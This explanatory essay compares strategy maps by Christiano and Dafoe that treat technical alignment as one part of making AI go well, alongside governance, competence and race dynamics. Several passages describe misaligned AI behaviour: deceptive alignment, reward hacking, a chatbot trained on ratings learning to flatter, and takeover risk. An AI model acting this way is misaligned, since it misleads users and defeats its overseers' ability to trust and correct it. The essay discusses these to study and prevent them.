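# Strategy maps that treat technical alignment as one part of making AI go well

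## What does it mean to call alignment one part of making AI go well?

Since about 2014, researchers and funders have written documents that divide the goal of making advanced artificial intelligence go well into named parts. Some of these documents take the form of a tree, while others are research agendas or lists of dangers. This section calls all of them "maps" and their parts "branches". The best-known maps each have a branch for technical alignment, which is research on building AI systems whose aims are the ones their designers or users intend, alongside branches for other matters, such as war between great powers, the distribution of wealth, and the time and trust that countries would need to decide well.

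Calling alignment "one part" of making AI go well means different things depending on how broadly an author defines alignment and what kind of map the author has drawn.

### The basic terms

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the problem of technical alignment. In an example that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) borrow from a textbook in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a designer tells the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its dirt container, so it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again, because that maximizes the amount cleaned, even though the owner wanted a clean floor. Technical alignment is the work of closing such gaps between the goal a system is given and the result people want, in systems far more capable than a vacuum cleaner.

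Intent alignment is a narrower notion from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. If an assistant buys you apples because it thinks you like them, when you actually prefer oranges, Christiano counts it as aligned because it was wrong about your tastes but was trying to do what you want. An aligned AI may also misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano used the term in the same sense in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

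Other writers define alignment more broadly. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some entity, which could be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, the assistant with the apples has arguably fallen short. The difference matters for any map, because whatever an author leaves out of alignment needs its own branch or it will be missing from the map. If "aligned" means acting on the values of all humanity, the alignment branch already includes deciding whose values count and how to settle conflicts between them. Christiano deliberately left out the problem of working out which thing is right, because the subproblems he excluded seemed to him much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

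AI governance covers the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and also the study of them. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) contrasts it with AI safety, in which researchers work on the technical question of how to build AI. Governance researchers work on the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI. Liability law is a simple example, because even when a self-driving car does exactly what its designers intended, the law still has to determine who should pay if someone dies. Russell and colleagues remark that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the carmakers might still get 20,000 lawsuits.

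Transformative AI is a term for AI with very large effects, whatever its inner workings. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) required a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments would qualify if it sped up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it could do little else. Dafoe required only "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", a broader definition that brings more political issues onto a strategy map. For example, Dafoe named new tools of state repression among the ways in which AI could be transformative, whereas Karnofsky thought it would depend on the details whether something like a leap in surveillance counted.

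### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if the result cannot come about without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives oxygen and water as examples of necessary conditions for human life. Oxygen is not sufficient, because someone lost in a desert has plenty of it and still dies within days without water. Several necessary conditions together can also fall short, since a person with both oxygen and water will still starve without food. Swartz (1997) devotes a section of *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* to such cases.

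Writers who call alignment one part of making AI go well usually mean that it is necessary, and they either leave open whether it is sufficient or deny that it is. Even if alignment is the most urgent problem, solving it may not be enough. A doctor whose patient is both choking and badly dehydrated clears the airway first, but the patient still needs water. Similarly, a researcher can think alignment is the most pressing problem in the field, spend a whole career on it, and still believe that solving it would leave the world in serious danger.

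Few of the mapmakers use "necessary" and "sufficient" strictly, since the world might also get lucky. Dafoe does use the words, but he hedges, writing that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks of advanced AI. Without such institutions, he adds, it might take a technical miracle to come through safely. He presumably wrote "close to" because such a miracle would make the institutions unnecessary.

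### Four forms of map

An author who draws a tree of subgoals makes the strongest claim, because they put a goal at the top and, below it, everything that must be achieved to meet it. Christiano's 2019 tree is most naturally read this way, at least in its top row. If a branch is missing from such a tree, the author has implied that the goal is reachable without it or has put it under another heading. But an omission may have another reason. A commenter summarising for the Alignment Newsletter the post that presents the tree, *ai alignment landscape* (2019), noticed that Christiano had marked an extra cost of safety under alignment but none under society's handling of AI's effects. The commenter put the gap down to lack of space on the slide.

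In a list of risks, by contrast, each entry could ruin the outcome by itself. Avoiding all of them is therefore necessary, and avoiding any single one is not sufficient unless it is the only entry. Dafoe's agenda opens with such a list, in which AI that is not fully aligned with human values is one of four sources of catastrophe. A risk missing from such a list may still be real, since the author may have thought it small or, like Dafoe, collected only the extreme cases.

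A list of research questions is an even weaker guide to what matters, because it lists what people do not know. A topic may be absent because somebody has already answered the question, because it lies outside the author's expertise, or because nobody has thought of it. The space a topic gets does not show how important it is either. Dafoe warns that he had to cover subjects beyond his competence, some in less detail than their importance deserved, and that readers should not expect strong advice about what to work on first.

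A ranking of outcomes puts the ways the future could go in order, without setting conditions that have to be met. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 ranking has misaligned AI at the bottom. He allows that there are probably many outcomes he did not name, and that the order is not absolute. An outcome missing from a ranking has simply not been compared with the rest. Rankings are easy to misread because the worst outcome naturally gets the most attention, but avoiding it leaves all the others possible, including the second worst. Karnofsky's ranking therefore gives a reason to work on alignment, but also a reason to think that alignment will not be enough.

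Real documents mix these forms. Dafoe's agenda has a list of risks in its introduction and a far longer list of questions in its body, so AI safety appears twice, as a danger and as a field of study. Someone who quotes only one of these entries can describe it fairly and still give a poor account of the agenda.

### Maps from 2014 to 2018

According to Burden et al., writers on the dangers of advanced AI before 2014 mostly discussed how hard it is to specify a machine's goals and to predict what a superintelligent one would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gathered those ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014) and brought them to a much larger audience. The book centres on what he called the control problem. A designer can limit what the system can do or shape its goals, and *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reconstructs the argument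 that only shaping its goals has a chance of preventing a takeover. Following Bostrom, Christiano also spoke of "the AI control problem" before he settled on "alignment".

The book also covers strategy, which the Karlsruhe map lists separately under science and technology policies, such as slowing the development of superintelligence. When Dafoe recommended the book to newcomers to governance, he singled out the chapters on how fast an intelligence explosion might happen, whether one project could gain a decisive advantage, worlds with many competing powers, and "the strategic picture". None of these chapters is about how to give a machine the right aims. An online reading group on the book devoted a whole session, *Superintelligence 28*, to collaboration. Bostrom's proposal that superintelligence be developed "only for the benefit of all of humanity" is also part of the book's strategic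 material, and it reappears in Dafoe's slides for *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* next to a scheme for sharing enormous AI profits.

Russell and colleagues published their paper in AI Magazine in 2015, a year after the book. It drew on input from people at a conference that year on the future of AI, and it became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Its first heading is economics, with questions about which jobs machines will take, in what order, and what policies could help the people who lose them. Law and ethics come next, covering liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and the duties of computer scientists. The computer science section follows. It separates verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?") and adds security and human control. Russell and colleagues warn twice that their examples are not exhaustive.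 Economics, law and ethics all appear under short-term priorities, however. The long-term part, on systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, returns to engineering and opens with verification. The paper therefore sets social questions beside technical ones, but most clearly for the AI of the near future.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) applied the social questions to the extreme case of superintelligence. They had written a first version in 2016, titled *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. They did not want to argue for one view of a good society, since people disagree about what that is, so they asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change the emphasis that people of many persuasions give to various aims. For example, someone who now gives economic equality an emphasis *X* should give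 it *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) under the special circumstances *Y* of a transition to superintelligence. Here *f* is a fairly simple rule that holds across ideologies, such as adding a fixed amount. They call the result a "vector field" because it gives a direction of change from many starting points.

The paper sorts its conclusions under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. AI safety is one of four items under efficiency, alongside fast progress, the ability to stabilise the world if coordination fails, and the avoidance of chaos. Even that item is only half technical, because it calls both for techniques that make a superintelligent system behave as intended at a tolerable cost and for conditions in which developers will actually use them. Under allocation, the paper argues that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the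 risk from it, so fairness entitles her to a share of the gains, which no alignment technique would deliver to her. The paper doesn't claim that its list is complete, and the list fits none of the four forms exactly. It is closest to a tree of subgoals, except that a policy can satisfy each item to varying degrees.

### The three maps that followed

The three best-known maps are Dafoe's 2018 agenda, Christiano's 2019 tree and Karnofsky's "most important century" writings. They came out of a small circle, so where they agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers. Dafoe thanks Karnofsky as one of the people whose thinking mattered most to the agenda. Bostrom and colleagues thank Christiano for comments, and Karnofsky refers readers to the Bostrom paper.

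The maps had different purposes. Dafoe had called for research on "AI grand strategy" in a 2017 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. He wrote the agenda to orient researchers in a field that scholars had almost entirely neglected, and he addressed it to people who already prioritized extreme stakes. Christiano drew the tree for a 2019 talk at the same conference series to show where his work fit. He highlighted the boxes in which he spent most of his time and said he often wished people were clearer about some of the distinctions. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that many possible actions on advanced AI might make matters better or worse, and that it is hard to say which. He ranked the possible outcomes to weigh the case for caution against the case for developing it first.

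## What does Christiano's 2019 tree put beside alignment?

Christiano was working at OpenAI when he spoke at EA Global in 2019. That October he posted the talk's overview slide online in *ai alignment landscape*. A written version of the talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, followed in April 2020.

The slide is a tree whose main boxes are:

- Make AI go well
  - Make AI competent
  - Make AI aligned
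    - Pay the alignment tax
    - Reduce the alignment tax
      - Advance algorithms that are easy to align
      - Make existing algorithms alignable
        - Planning
        - Deduction
        - Learning
          - Outer alignment
          - Inner alignment
  - Cope with the impacts of AI

The boxes Christiano highlighted as his own work are on the alignment side. Rohin Shah (2019) summarised the tree for the Alignment Newsletter in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* and noted that Christiano was mostly thinking about how to align systems that learn. In the tree, the branch leading to that work starts at making AI aligned, then goes to reducing the alignment tax, making existing algorithms alignable, and finally learning.

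### The top row

A hypothetical example shows how the three boxes in the top row differ. A company wants a safe medicine, but its AI system has learned to find molecules that pass the company's safety tests. The system picks a molecule with side effects that the tests miss. This is a failure of alignment because the system was trying to pass the tests, not to find a safe drug.

A system trying to find a safe drug could still harm patients by misjudging how the liver breaks the molecule down. Christiano's tree puts that failure under competence, which includes how reliably an AI understands people and situations.

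Suppose an army asks for a nerve agent from a system that is excellent at chemistry and tries to do what its operator wants. The system would do this well, so any protection has to come from elsewhere, such as export controls or a treaty. That work belongs under coping with the impacts of AI. This very broad category could also include mass unemployment and arms races, because both can happen with AI that serves its owners faithfully.

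Christiano puts competence and coping beside alignment in the top row of his tree of subgoals, which implies that alignment alone will not make AI go well. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as going well. Competence belongs in the tree because Christiano's goal is a good outcome, which includes benefits such as medicines. It would be an odd subgoal if the aim were only to avoid a catastrophe, because very weak AI systems cannot take over anything and the danger grows as they get better.

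### Why Christiano separates intent from competence

The patients in the example might not care whether the system that poisoned them was misaligned or incompetent. In the talk, Christiano still put the two problems in separate boxes, partly because he expected the problem of intent to persist even in very sophisticated systems. Competence, by contrast, may improve as AI advances, since a more capable system should make fewer mistakes, including mistakes about what people want.

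Greater competence can also make bad intent more dangerous. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Christiano imagined AI systems that want a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The future would be some compromise between the two. If the systems are much more competent than people, the compromise may be so unfavourable that almost everything ends up as paperclips. The interviewer asked how this could be so much worse than having a really bad employee. Christiano called the comparison "not that bad" and said he might disagree with some other alignment researchers on this point.

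An AI with good intent may need only modest competence to keep people safe. An assistant that is trying to help you can be wrong about which fruit you like and still know that you don't want to die. Christiano had earlier made a similar argument about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or fix their mistakes in building it. He expected a sufficiently corrigible system to become more corrigible over time, so its designers would not have to get corrigibility exactly right at the start. In the talk, he described intent alignment as perhaps "the minimal thing you want out of your AI".

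However, the line between alignment and competence is hard to draw precisely. Christiano called his definition of alignment extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He thought "what the operator wants" was even more of a problem. He counted clarifying that phrase as part of alignment, while finding out that a particular operator prefers oranges counts as competence. Many questions about human values fall between these two.

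A commenter in the online discussion objected that the definition moves crucial and urgent problems out of alignment and into competence, and implies that they matter less. One of the commenter's examples was helping people understand their values and defend those values against manipulation.

For example, a well-meaning AI could talk millions of people out of values they would have kept on reflection. The loss would be very hard to undo, even though nobody had intended harm.

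### The alignment tax

Christiano's first division under "make AI aligned" concerns the alignment tax, the extra burden of an aligned system compared with an unaligned alternative. According to *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, the word "tax" can mislead because the burden may consist of developers' time, extra computing power or worse performance as well as money.

Christiano once gave an interviewer an example of how keeping control can reduce performance. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse whatever they do not understand and permanently give up many things AI could do for them.

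At one extreme there is no tax. An aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so developers have no reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, and people must choose between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. LessWrong puts the likely truth somewhere in between. The idea is older than the tree: the reading list in EA Forum's *alignment tax* includes a 2017 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with the title "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.)

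Christiano's tree has two responses to the tax, paying it and reducing it. As an invented example, suppose an unaligned system is worth 100 to its developer and an aligned one is worth 90, so the tax is 10. These figures exclude the harm an unaligned system might do to other people, who therefore want the developer to pay the tax. If the developer is willing to give up only 4 for safety, it will deploy the unaligned system.

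Research can reduce the tax. If a better training method makes the aligned system worth 97, the gap shrinks to 3, which is less than the 4 the developer is willing to lose. The developer then chooses the aligned system without outside pressure.

An agreement with rivals can get the same developer to pay the tax. Suppose 7 of the 10 points it would lose come from customers who would leave for a rival's unaligned system. If all the rivals promise to sell only aligned systems, those customers have no reason to leave, and the developer loses only 3 points, which is within the 4 it will accept. The agreement doesn't improve the aligned system itself, so each company could still gain by cheating, and the agreement will probably need inspectors. Persuasion can also work if it raises the amount the developer will give up from 4 to 10. The EA Forum entry lists both persuading individual actors and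 helping groups to coordinate.

The two responses also help each other. An agreement is easier to keep when cheating gains a company 3 than when it gains 10.

Suppose that research closes the gap completely, so that both systems are worth 100. The tax is only the difference between the two systems, so it would also be zero if both made so many mistakes that they were worth only 60. Competence therefore remains a separate problem. So does coping, since an aligned system might be worth 100 to a secret police force because it does what the police want. Closing the gap could make coping more urgent if developers who had held back over safety concerns then deployed their systems sooner.

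Paying the tax is mostly a job for people who can persuade companies, write laws or negotiate treaties. Only reducing the tax, the other half of this level, is technical alignment in the usual sense. The alignment branch of Christiano's tree therefore includes some AI governance. A reader who takes "make AI aligned" to mean only technical research will miss this and the two neighbouring branches.

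The phrase "alignment tax" has since acquired other meanings. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for the side effects that training a language model towards one value has on its behaviour on other values. The study tested four models with 29,568 samples, each combining a scenario, a value and an action. Interventions that achieved similar gains on the target value could have very different effects on the rest. Christiano's tax is instead the disadvantage of choosing an aligned system over an unaligned one.

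### How research might reduce the tax

One way to reduce the tax is to advance the kinds of AI that are easiest to align. In the talk, Christiano contrasted a system that acts on beliefs people can interpret with an opaque black box optimised for results. Someone who expects the interpretable kind to be easier to align can reduce the tax by improving that kind. Christiano said this view was not very unusual among academics, and he attributed it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded.

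In the invented numbers, an interpretable system might be worth 80 today, compared with 100 for the black box, but aligning it would reduce its value very little further. The researcher would try to raise the 80. The risk is that black boxes improve just as fast and the gap remains.

The other way is to take an algorithm that developers might use anyway and find an aligned version whose added drawbacks they would accept. Researchers who do this don't have to persuade the whole industry to change direction, but they do have to work with whatever designs it prefers, including ones that are hard to align.

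The next level of the tree lists three kinds of algorithm. Planning searches for actions that lead to a desired outcome, as a chess program does when it compares moves. Deduction derives conclusions from premises, as a theorem prover does. Learning adjusts the system through training until it does well on examples or earns a high score. Christiano concentrated on learning, where he distinguished two problems.

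Outer alignment is the problem of designing an objective that rewards the behaviour people want. For example, a shop might train a chatbot to earn high ratings from customers who rate flattery highly. A chatbot that pursues ratings perfectly will flatter them, so the fault is in the objective.

Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that the system pursues the intended objective. For example, engineers might train a delivery robot in offices where the post room is always at the end of the corridor. They reward it for reaching the post room, which is what they want it to do. But the robot may learn to head for the end of the corridor, and nobody will notice until it enters a building with a different layout. Christiano made the general point with the example of evolution, which optimised humans for reproductive fitness without giving them the aim of maximising it.

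Christiano also argued in the talk that training AI on human data would not be enough, and that researchers need ways to build systems that pursue human values even where people don't clearly understand those values.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after he left OpenAI, works on problems from this part of the tree. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a plan to describe the algorithms inside a model as it trains. Developers could then look for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only as a means to some other end, and for reward hacking, in which it exploits flaws in its scoring. They would train against both with "a manageable alignment tax".

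The plan includes a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, which addresses outer alignment. An optional ingredient is a tool for checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons", which is closer to inner alignment. ARC presents these results as conditional on the ingredients working as hoped.

### Shah's comments on the tree

In a comment, Shah attributed the absence of a tax under coping to lack of space. He expected coping to need extra work too, though perhaps not technical work. He was more sympathetic to the tax's absence under competence, because he thought the main technical problem for long-term safety was giving powerful AI the right motivation. He hoped that a system trying to do what people want would check with them before taking unusual and irreversible actions, which would make the reliability of its other abilities less important.

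Developers also have commercial reasons to make their products competent, which may be another reason to leave a tax out of that part of the tree. But a company may see little profit in preventing a failure that happens once in ten million uses. Shah's hope also depends on some competence, because a system has to recognise that an action is irreversible before it can ask about it. He accepted that techniques such as verification and adversarial training, which exposes a system to deliberately difficult inputs, might still be needed to make the alignment itself reliable.

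He also pointed out that strategy and policy work appears in two places. Some of it makes people better able to take on the burdens of improving AI systems, and some helps society handle their effects. Better coordination can often do both. Shah gave the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first released only in part because it feared misuse. Because of concerns about publishing it, researchers had a chance to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, which he put with the technical burdens. They also coordinated on when to withhold a model, which he put with handling impacts.

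One could easily swap the two, because a detector helps society cope with a flood of artificial text, and withholding a model is a sacrifice its developer makes for safety. The example supports Shah's point about overlap better than a firm border between the boxes.

Christiano says little about the kind of AI he has in mind until the fourth level below the goal, where planning, deduction and learning appear. Shah's remaining doubt was whether the levels above would make as much sense for, say, a very powerful deductive algorithm. That would depend on how the algorithm had become so powerful. If a theorem prover only derives what follows from its premises, it is hard to say whether it is "trying" to do what its operator wants, and most of the danger might lie in how people use its theorems. This doubt matters less for the systems companies have built since 2019, because their abilities come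 largely from learning.

### What Christiano later said about the other branches

In 2020, Christiano commented on a blog post by Andrew Critch, a researcher who argues that aligning one AI system with one user leaves serious dangers from interactions among many systems and users. Christiano fully agreed that solving alignment would still leave plenty of serious problems, but questioned whether these interactions needed separate work so early. In the AXRP interview a year later, he said that misalignment was the danger he thought about most, but that AI could also go badly in other ways.

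Both remarks are consistent with the tree. They are strong evidence that Christiano does not think alignment is sufficient, but they give little indication of how he would divide money or researchers among the three branches. In his 2021 written question session, *AMA*, he compared kinds of technical research. He rated work on formal problems as probably less good than work he considered more directly applicable, "though not by a huge factor". He favoured applying formal analysis to some deployed systems, but doubted whether it could replace or complement other safety work.

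By 2023 Christiano was spending time on another part of the tree. In *Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he discussed his push for AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance which dangerous capabilities would require it to add safeguards or stop. These policies are largely a way of getting companies to pay the alignment tax, although safeguards against a customer who wants a bioweapon, which he also discussed, belong under coping.

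The interview also covered whether Christiano regretted helping to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, and whether alignment research is bound to have dual uses. A method that gets a model to try to do what its users want also makes the model a more attractive product, and the income can pay for more capable models. Work in the alignment box may therefore speed up progress in the competence box and leave society less time to cope with the results.

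## What does Dafoe's 2018 agenda put beside alignment?

Christiano's tree has a single box for everything society does about the effects of AI. Most of Allan Dafoe's 53-page research agenda, published about a year earlier in August 2018, covers the kind of work that belongs in that box. Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, was then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford University.

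To show why the field matters, Dafoe imagines a leading AI lab that sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in persuasion, cyber-operations or AI research itself. The lab doesn't know which abilities will come first, how hard it will be to make the system safe, or how to release it in a way that benefits the world. Technical alignment helps make the system safe, but the lab would still need a plan for releasing it, and governments would need a way to stop companies and countries from racing each other recklessly.

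### Three clusters and a city

Dafoe divides the research into three clusters with three sections each:

- Technical landscape
  - Mapping technical possibilities
  - Assessing AI progress
  - AI safety
- AI politics
  - Domestic and mass politics
  - International political economy
  - International security
- AI ideal governance
  - Values and principles
  - Institutions and mechanisms
  - Positive visions

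Dafoe compares the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance to parts of building a new city. The technical landscape is like facts such as the price and strength of steel, which limit what anyone can build. AI politics is like the competing aims of developers, residents and businesses, the ways their rivalry can hurt all of them, and the deals that might prevent this. Ideal governance is like the master plan, with the infrastructure, laws and norms of the best city people could agree on.

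In this comparison, alignment corresponds to the steel. Governance researchers need to know how well alignment methods work, but other people develop them, just as a city planner needs to know how much weight a beam can carry but doesn't make the beams.

The technical landscape starts with the speed of progress. If most of the important abilities arrive at once, there is little point in studying their order. Dafoe illustrates how progress could jump using a function in which it equals the smallest of three inputs, min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*). If *X* is 0 while *Y* and *Z* are both 1, progress is 0, and raising *X* alone to 1 raises progress to 1. For example, if a large stock of computers already exists, finding the right algorithm could cause a jump. Other questions in this cluster are whether new abilities will favour attack or defence, and how well trends in computing power, data and talent can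 forecast progress.

AI politics covers what people will do with these possibilities. Dictators have historically needed soldiers willing to fire on crowds, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. But AI could also help citizens act together. In one of Dafoe's examples, an American promises to vote for a third-party candidate if 40% of the other voters agree to do the same. The economic questions include whether a few companies will capture most of the profits and whether countries will undercut each other's taxes to attract them.

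Dafoe calls international security potentially the most important topic in AI politics. He asks when governments would take control of AI research, what could start a race between them, and how they could end one. The weakest kind of international agency would only set safety standards, which he considers feasible and almost certainly worth doing. A stronger agency would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, and a still stronger one would enforce the rules itself. The strongest would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for nuclear materials after the Second World War.

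Research on ideal governance is about what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe wants to know which values very different groups could accept, who should be entitled to make which decisions, and what simple vision of the benefits might persuade rivals to work together. One practical reason to start early is that it may be easier to agree on sharing the wealth from AI before anyone knows who will get rich from it. Dafoe says this cluster is the least developed of the three, and it gets only four pages, compared with fourteen for AI politics.

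### Where alignment appears

AI safety is the third section of the technical landscape and takes up nine pages. Dafoe begins with accidents, which he divides into those caused by an AI being "too dumb" and those caused by it being "too clever". In the "flash crash" of 2010, an example of the first kind, automated trading programs made 20,000 erroneous trades and wiped about a trillion dollars off American markets before automatic safeguards stopped the fall.

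In one example of a clever failure, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating electronic circuit. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Dafoe expects more advanced systems to avoid some of the simple accidents but to have more of the clever ones.

He then lists six properties that people will want AI systems to have, following a framework by Tom Everitt and colleagues:

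- reliability and security
- corrigibility
- intelligibility
- correctly specified values
- limited capabilities
- guarantees of performance and safety

Dafoe connects the word "alignment" with specifying values. Technical alignment in the broader sense also includes corrigibility and draws on much of the rest of the section, so the whole section is a better guide to its place in the agenda than the entry on specifying values.

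The last three of the nine pages cover what AI safety implies for governance. Dafoe says in a footnote that he summarises only the aspects of safety especially relevant to governance, so the section is a briefing for people who work on something other than safety.

### Four sources of catastrophe

Misaligned AI is more prominent in the introduction, where it is one of four possible sources of catastrophe. Dafoe worries that people will build broadly superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values, and that this will lead to human extinction or some other permanent loss.

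Another source of risk is robust totalitarianism. Lie detectors, personalised manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to a small elite, and might make its rule very hard to end. This could happen even if all these systems were perfectly aligned with the leader who gives the orders.

A country might start a great-power war, possibly nuclear, because it expects a rival to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI. Such a war could also begin without anyone wanting it, if automated systems escalate a crisis faster than people can follow.

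The remaining source is the erosion of values through competition, which Dafoe thinks could happen even if people avoid the three more sudden catastrophes. Companies and countries repeatedly have to choose between something they value and staying competitive. Those that choose competitiveness gain wealth and power, and the others have to follow or fall behind. In a later overview of the field, Dafoe gives an example from Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for Congress. If anyone suggested breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to reply that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

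One objection is that people have become richer and freer through two centuries of fierce competition. Dafoe replies that this may have happened because industry made human workers more productive and states needed educated, cooperative citizens. If AI can replace those citizens, competition may stop working in their favour. He adds that life did not obviously improve after earlier revolutions, such as the invention of farming. The reply is plausible, but it depends on AI replacing human work more than it makes that work valuable, which Dafoe treats as an open question.

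Dafoe does not offer the four sources of risk as a forecast, and he writes in the agenda's preface that his focus on extreme risks doesn't necessarily mean they are likely or the most important. He concentrates on risks over opportunities because risks are often more urgent, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain. His slide deck *Governing the AI Revolution* lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that anyone who pays attention to a technology's risks must think them probable.

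### How a race makes misaligned AI more likely

Dafoe thinks the danger from misaligned AI is probably much greater if companies or countries are racing, because safety work takes time and money. Suppose a lab has a four-month lead over its rival and needs six months to test a new system properly. If it finishes the tests, the rival will release first. The lab may cut the tests to four months even though everyone there would prefer to wait, which leaves it less time to solve the same alignment problem.

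Labs cut their tests short only when being ahead of others is worth a lot. A lab that would do nearly as well in second place can finish its tests. Dafoe therefore defines a technology race as a contest in which relative advantage brings large gains.

The example also suggests that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. Dafoe finds this plausible but asks whether it is true in general, and cites an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which the race is fiercest when the competitors are far apart. If close races are more dangerous, there is a case for leading labs to keep their methods secret to protect their lead, but secrecy would also make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

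In the later overview, Dafoe uses a simple model to estimate how much risk rivals might accept. Two governments want the same prize, and each keeps raising the risk of disaster until one gives up. Under common assumptions, each government's expected loss from this risk is a third of what the prize is worth to it on average. For example, if each side's valuation of the prize is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average valuation is ½ and each side's expected loss is ⅙.

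Dafoe applies this to a leader who thinks the gain from winning would be as large as the loss from nuclear war. Such a leader should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. But that figure is an average in the model, so a government that valued winning unusually highly would accept a higher risk.

A real race could be even worse, because the model assumes that both sides understand the game and can see how much risk the other is taking. Dafoe mentions a joke among economists that the quickest way to raise $100 is to auction $10 and make the losing bidders pay too. In an AI race, each team may also convince itself that its system is safe and its rival's is unsafe, and take more risks in response.

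### Accidents and systemic risks

In the agenda, an AI accident is an undesired outcome from a particular system that somebody designed on purpose. Systemic risks arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems compete and cooperate, and AI may only amplify an existing danger. Dafoe's example is an unintended nuclear war that happens because AI changes the military balance faster than countries can develop new understandings and institutions.

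Dafoe explained how this might happen in a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He described AI that analyses data from satellites and undersea sensors to find a country's missile submarines, which deter a first strike by making retaliation certain. If the country could lose them without warning, and faster missiles also left it less time to decide, it might launch its own weapons at the first sign of an attack, even if every sensor and algorithm worked as its designers intended.

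Dafoe told Robert Wiblin in an interview that extreme systemic risks could emerge even if AI research stopped with the technology of 2018 and people only added data, sensors and computers. Besides nuclear instability, he named mass unemployment, a world economy dominated by a few companies, and surveillance combined with robotic repression. Using robots to fire on protesters seems closer to deliberate misuse than to systemic risk, so he was using the term loosely. His examples still support his main point, because none requires a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals.

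In a 2020 essay on the field, Dafoe compared what he called "structural risks" with the effects of the combustion engine, which include urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to blame any of these on one careless engineer or malicious driver. Someone could have prevented a crash caused by faulty brakes by testing them, but with structural risks there is often no one person who could have stopped the harm shortly before it happened.

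The two kinds of risk can occur together. If a lab skips its last two months of tests because of a rival and releases a misaligned system, the result is an accident, but the pressure behind it is structural. Either a better alignment method or an agreement between the labs might have prevented it.

### What governance needs to know about safety

Anyone who wants to negotiate such an agreement needs to know how much it takes to make AI safe. Dafoe proposes studying a "safety production function", which relates what developers put in to how much safety they get out. The inputs include money, talent, computing power, time for evaluation and a culture in which staff report risks.

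Dafoe argues that the difficulty of governance depends on how much performance a developer must give up for safety, which is close to what Christiano calls the alignment tax, and on how much extra performance is worth, especially a lead over rivals. The world can probably manage without radical new institutions if safety requires little loss of performance and a small lead brings little profit or power, but it may need them if either the loss or the gain is large.

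Dafoe sorts opinions about the technical problem by how much safety would cost. On the easy view, modest effort, say 1–10% of the system's development cost, will reliably prevent catastrophe. On the medium view, safety costs perhaps 10–100% of that amount. On the hard view, it costs more than the system itself, and the task is like building a rocket for a moon landing without ever having made a test launch. He also lists a fourth position, "We don't know."

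People who agree that the problem is of medium difficulty can still expect very different outcomes. Some think companies already have good reasons to make their products safe, as bridge builders do. Others think lawsuits and regulation will give companies those reasons after a few accidents. Dafoe points out that this assumes the world can recover from the early accidents. A less demanding hope is that people will muddle through, as they have so far with nuclear weapons.

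The pessimists think that profit, power and overconfidence will keep developers from being patient enough. On their view, two years of work on a finished system might be enough to make it safe, but nobody will wait that long. This illustrates why alignment needs other kinds of work beside it, since people could know how to solve the technical problem and still fail to do it.

Safety research also matters for inspection. Dafoe asks whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities. Inspectors might then examine the objectives without learning the technical secrets behind the capabilities. He also suggests that the nature of the safety problem could determine how much governance should rely on protecting whistleblowers or on giving AI scientists a say in decisions.

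### Do safety and governance cover everything?

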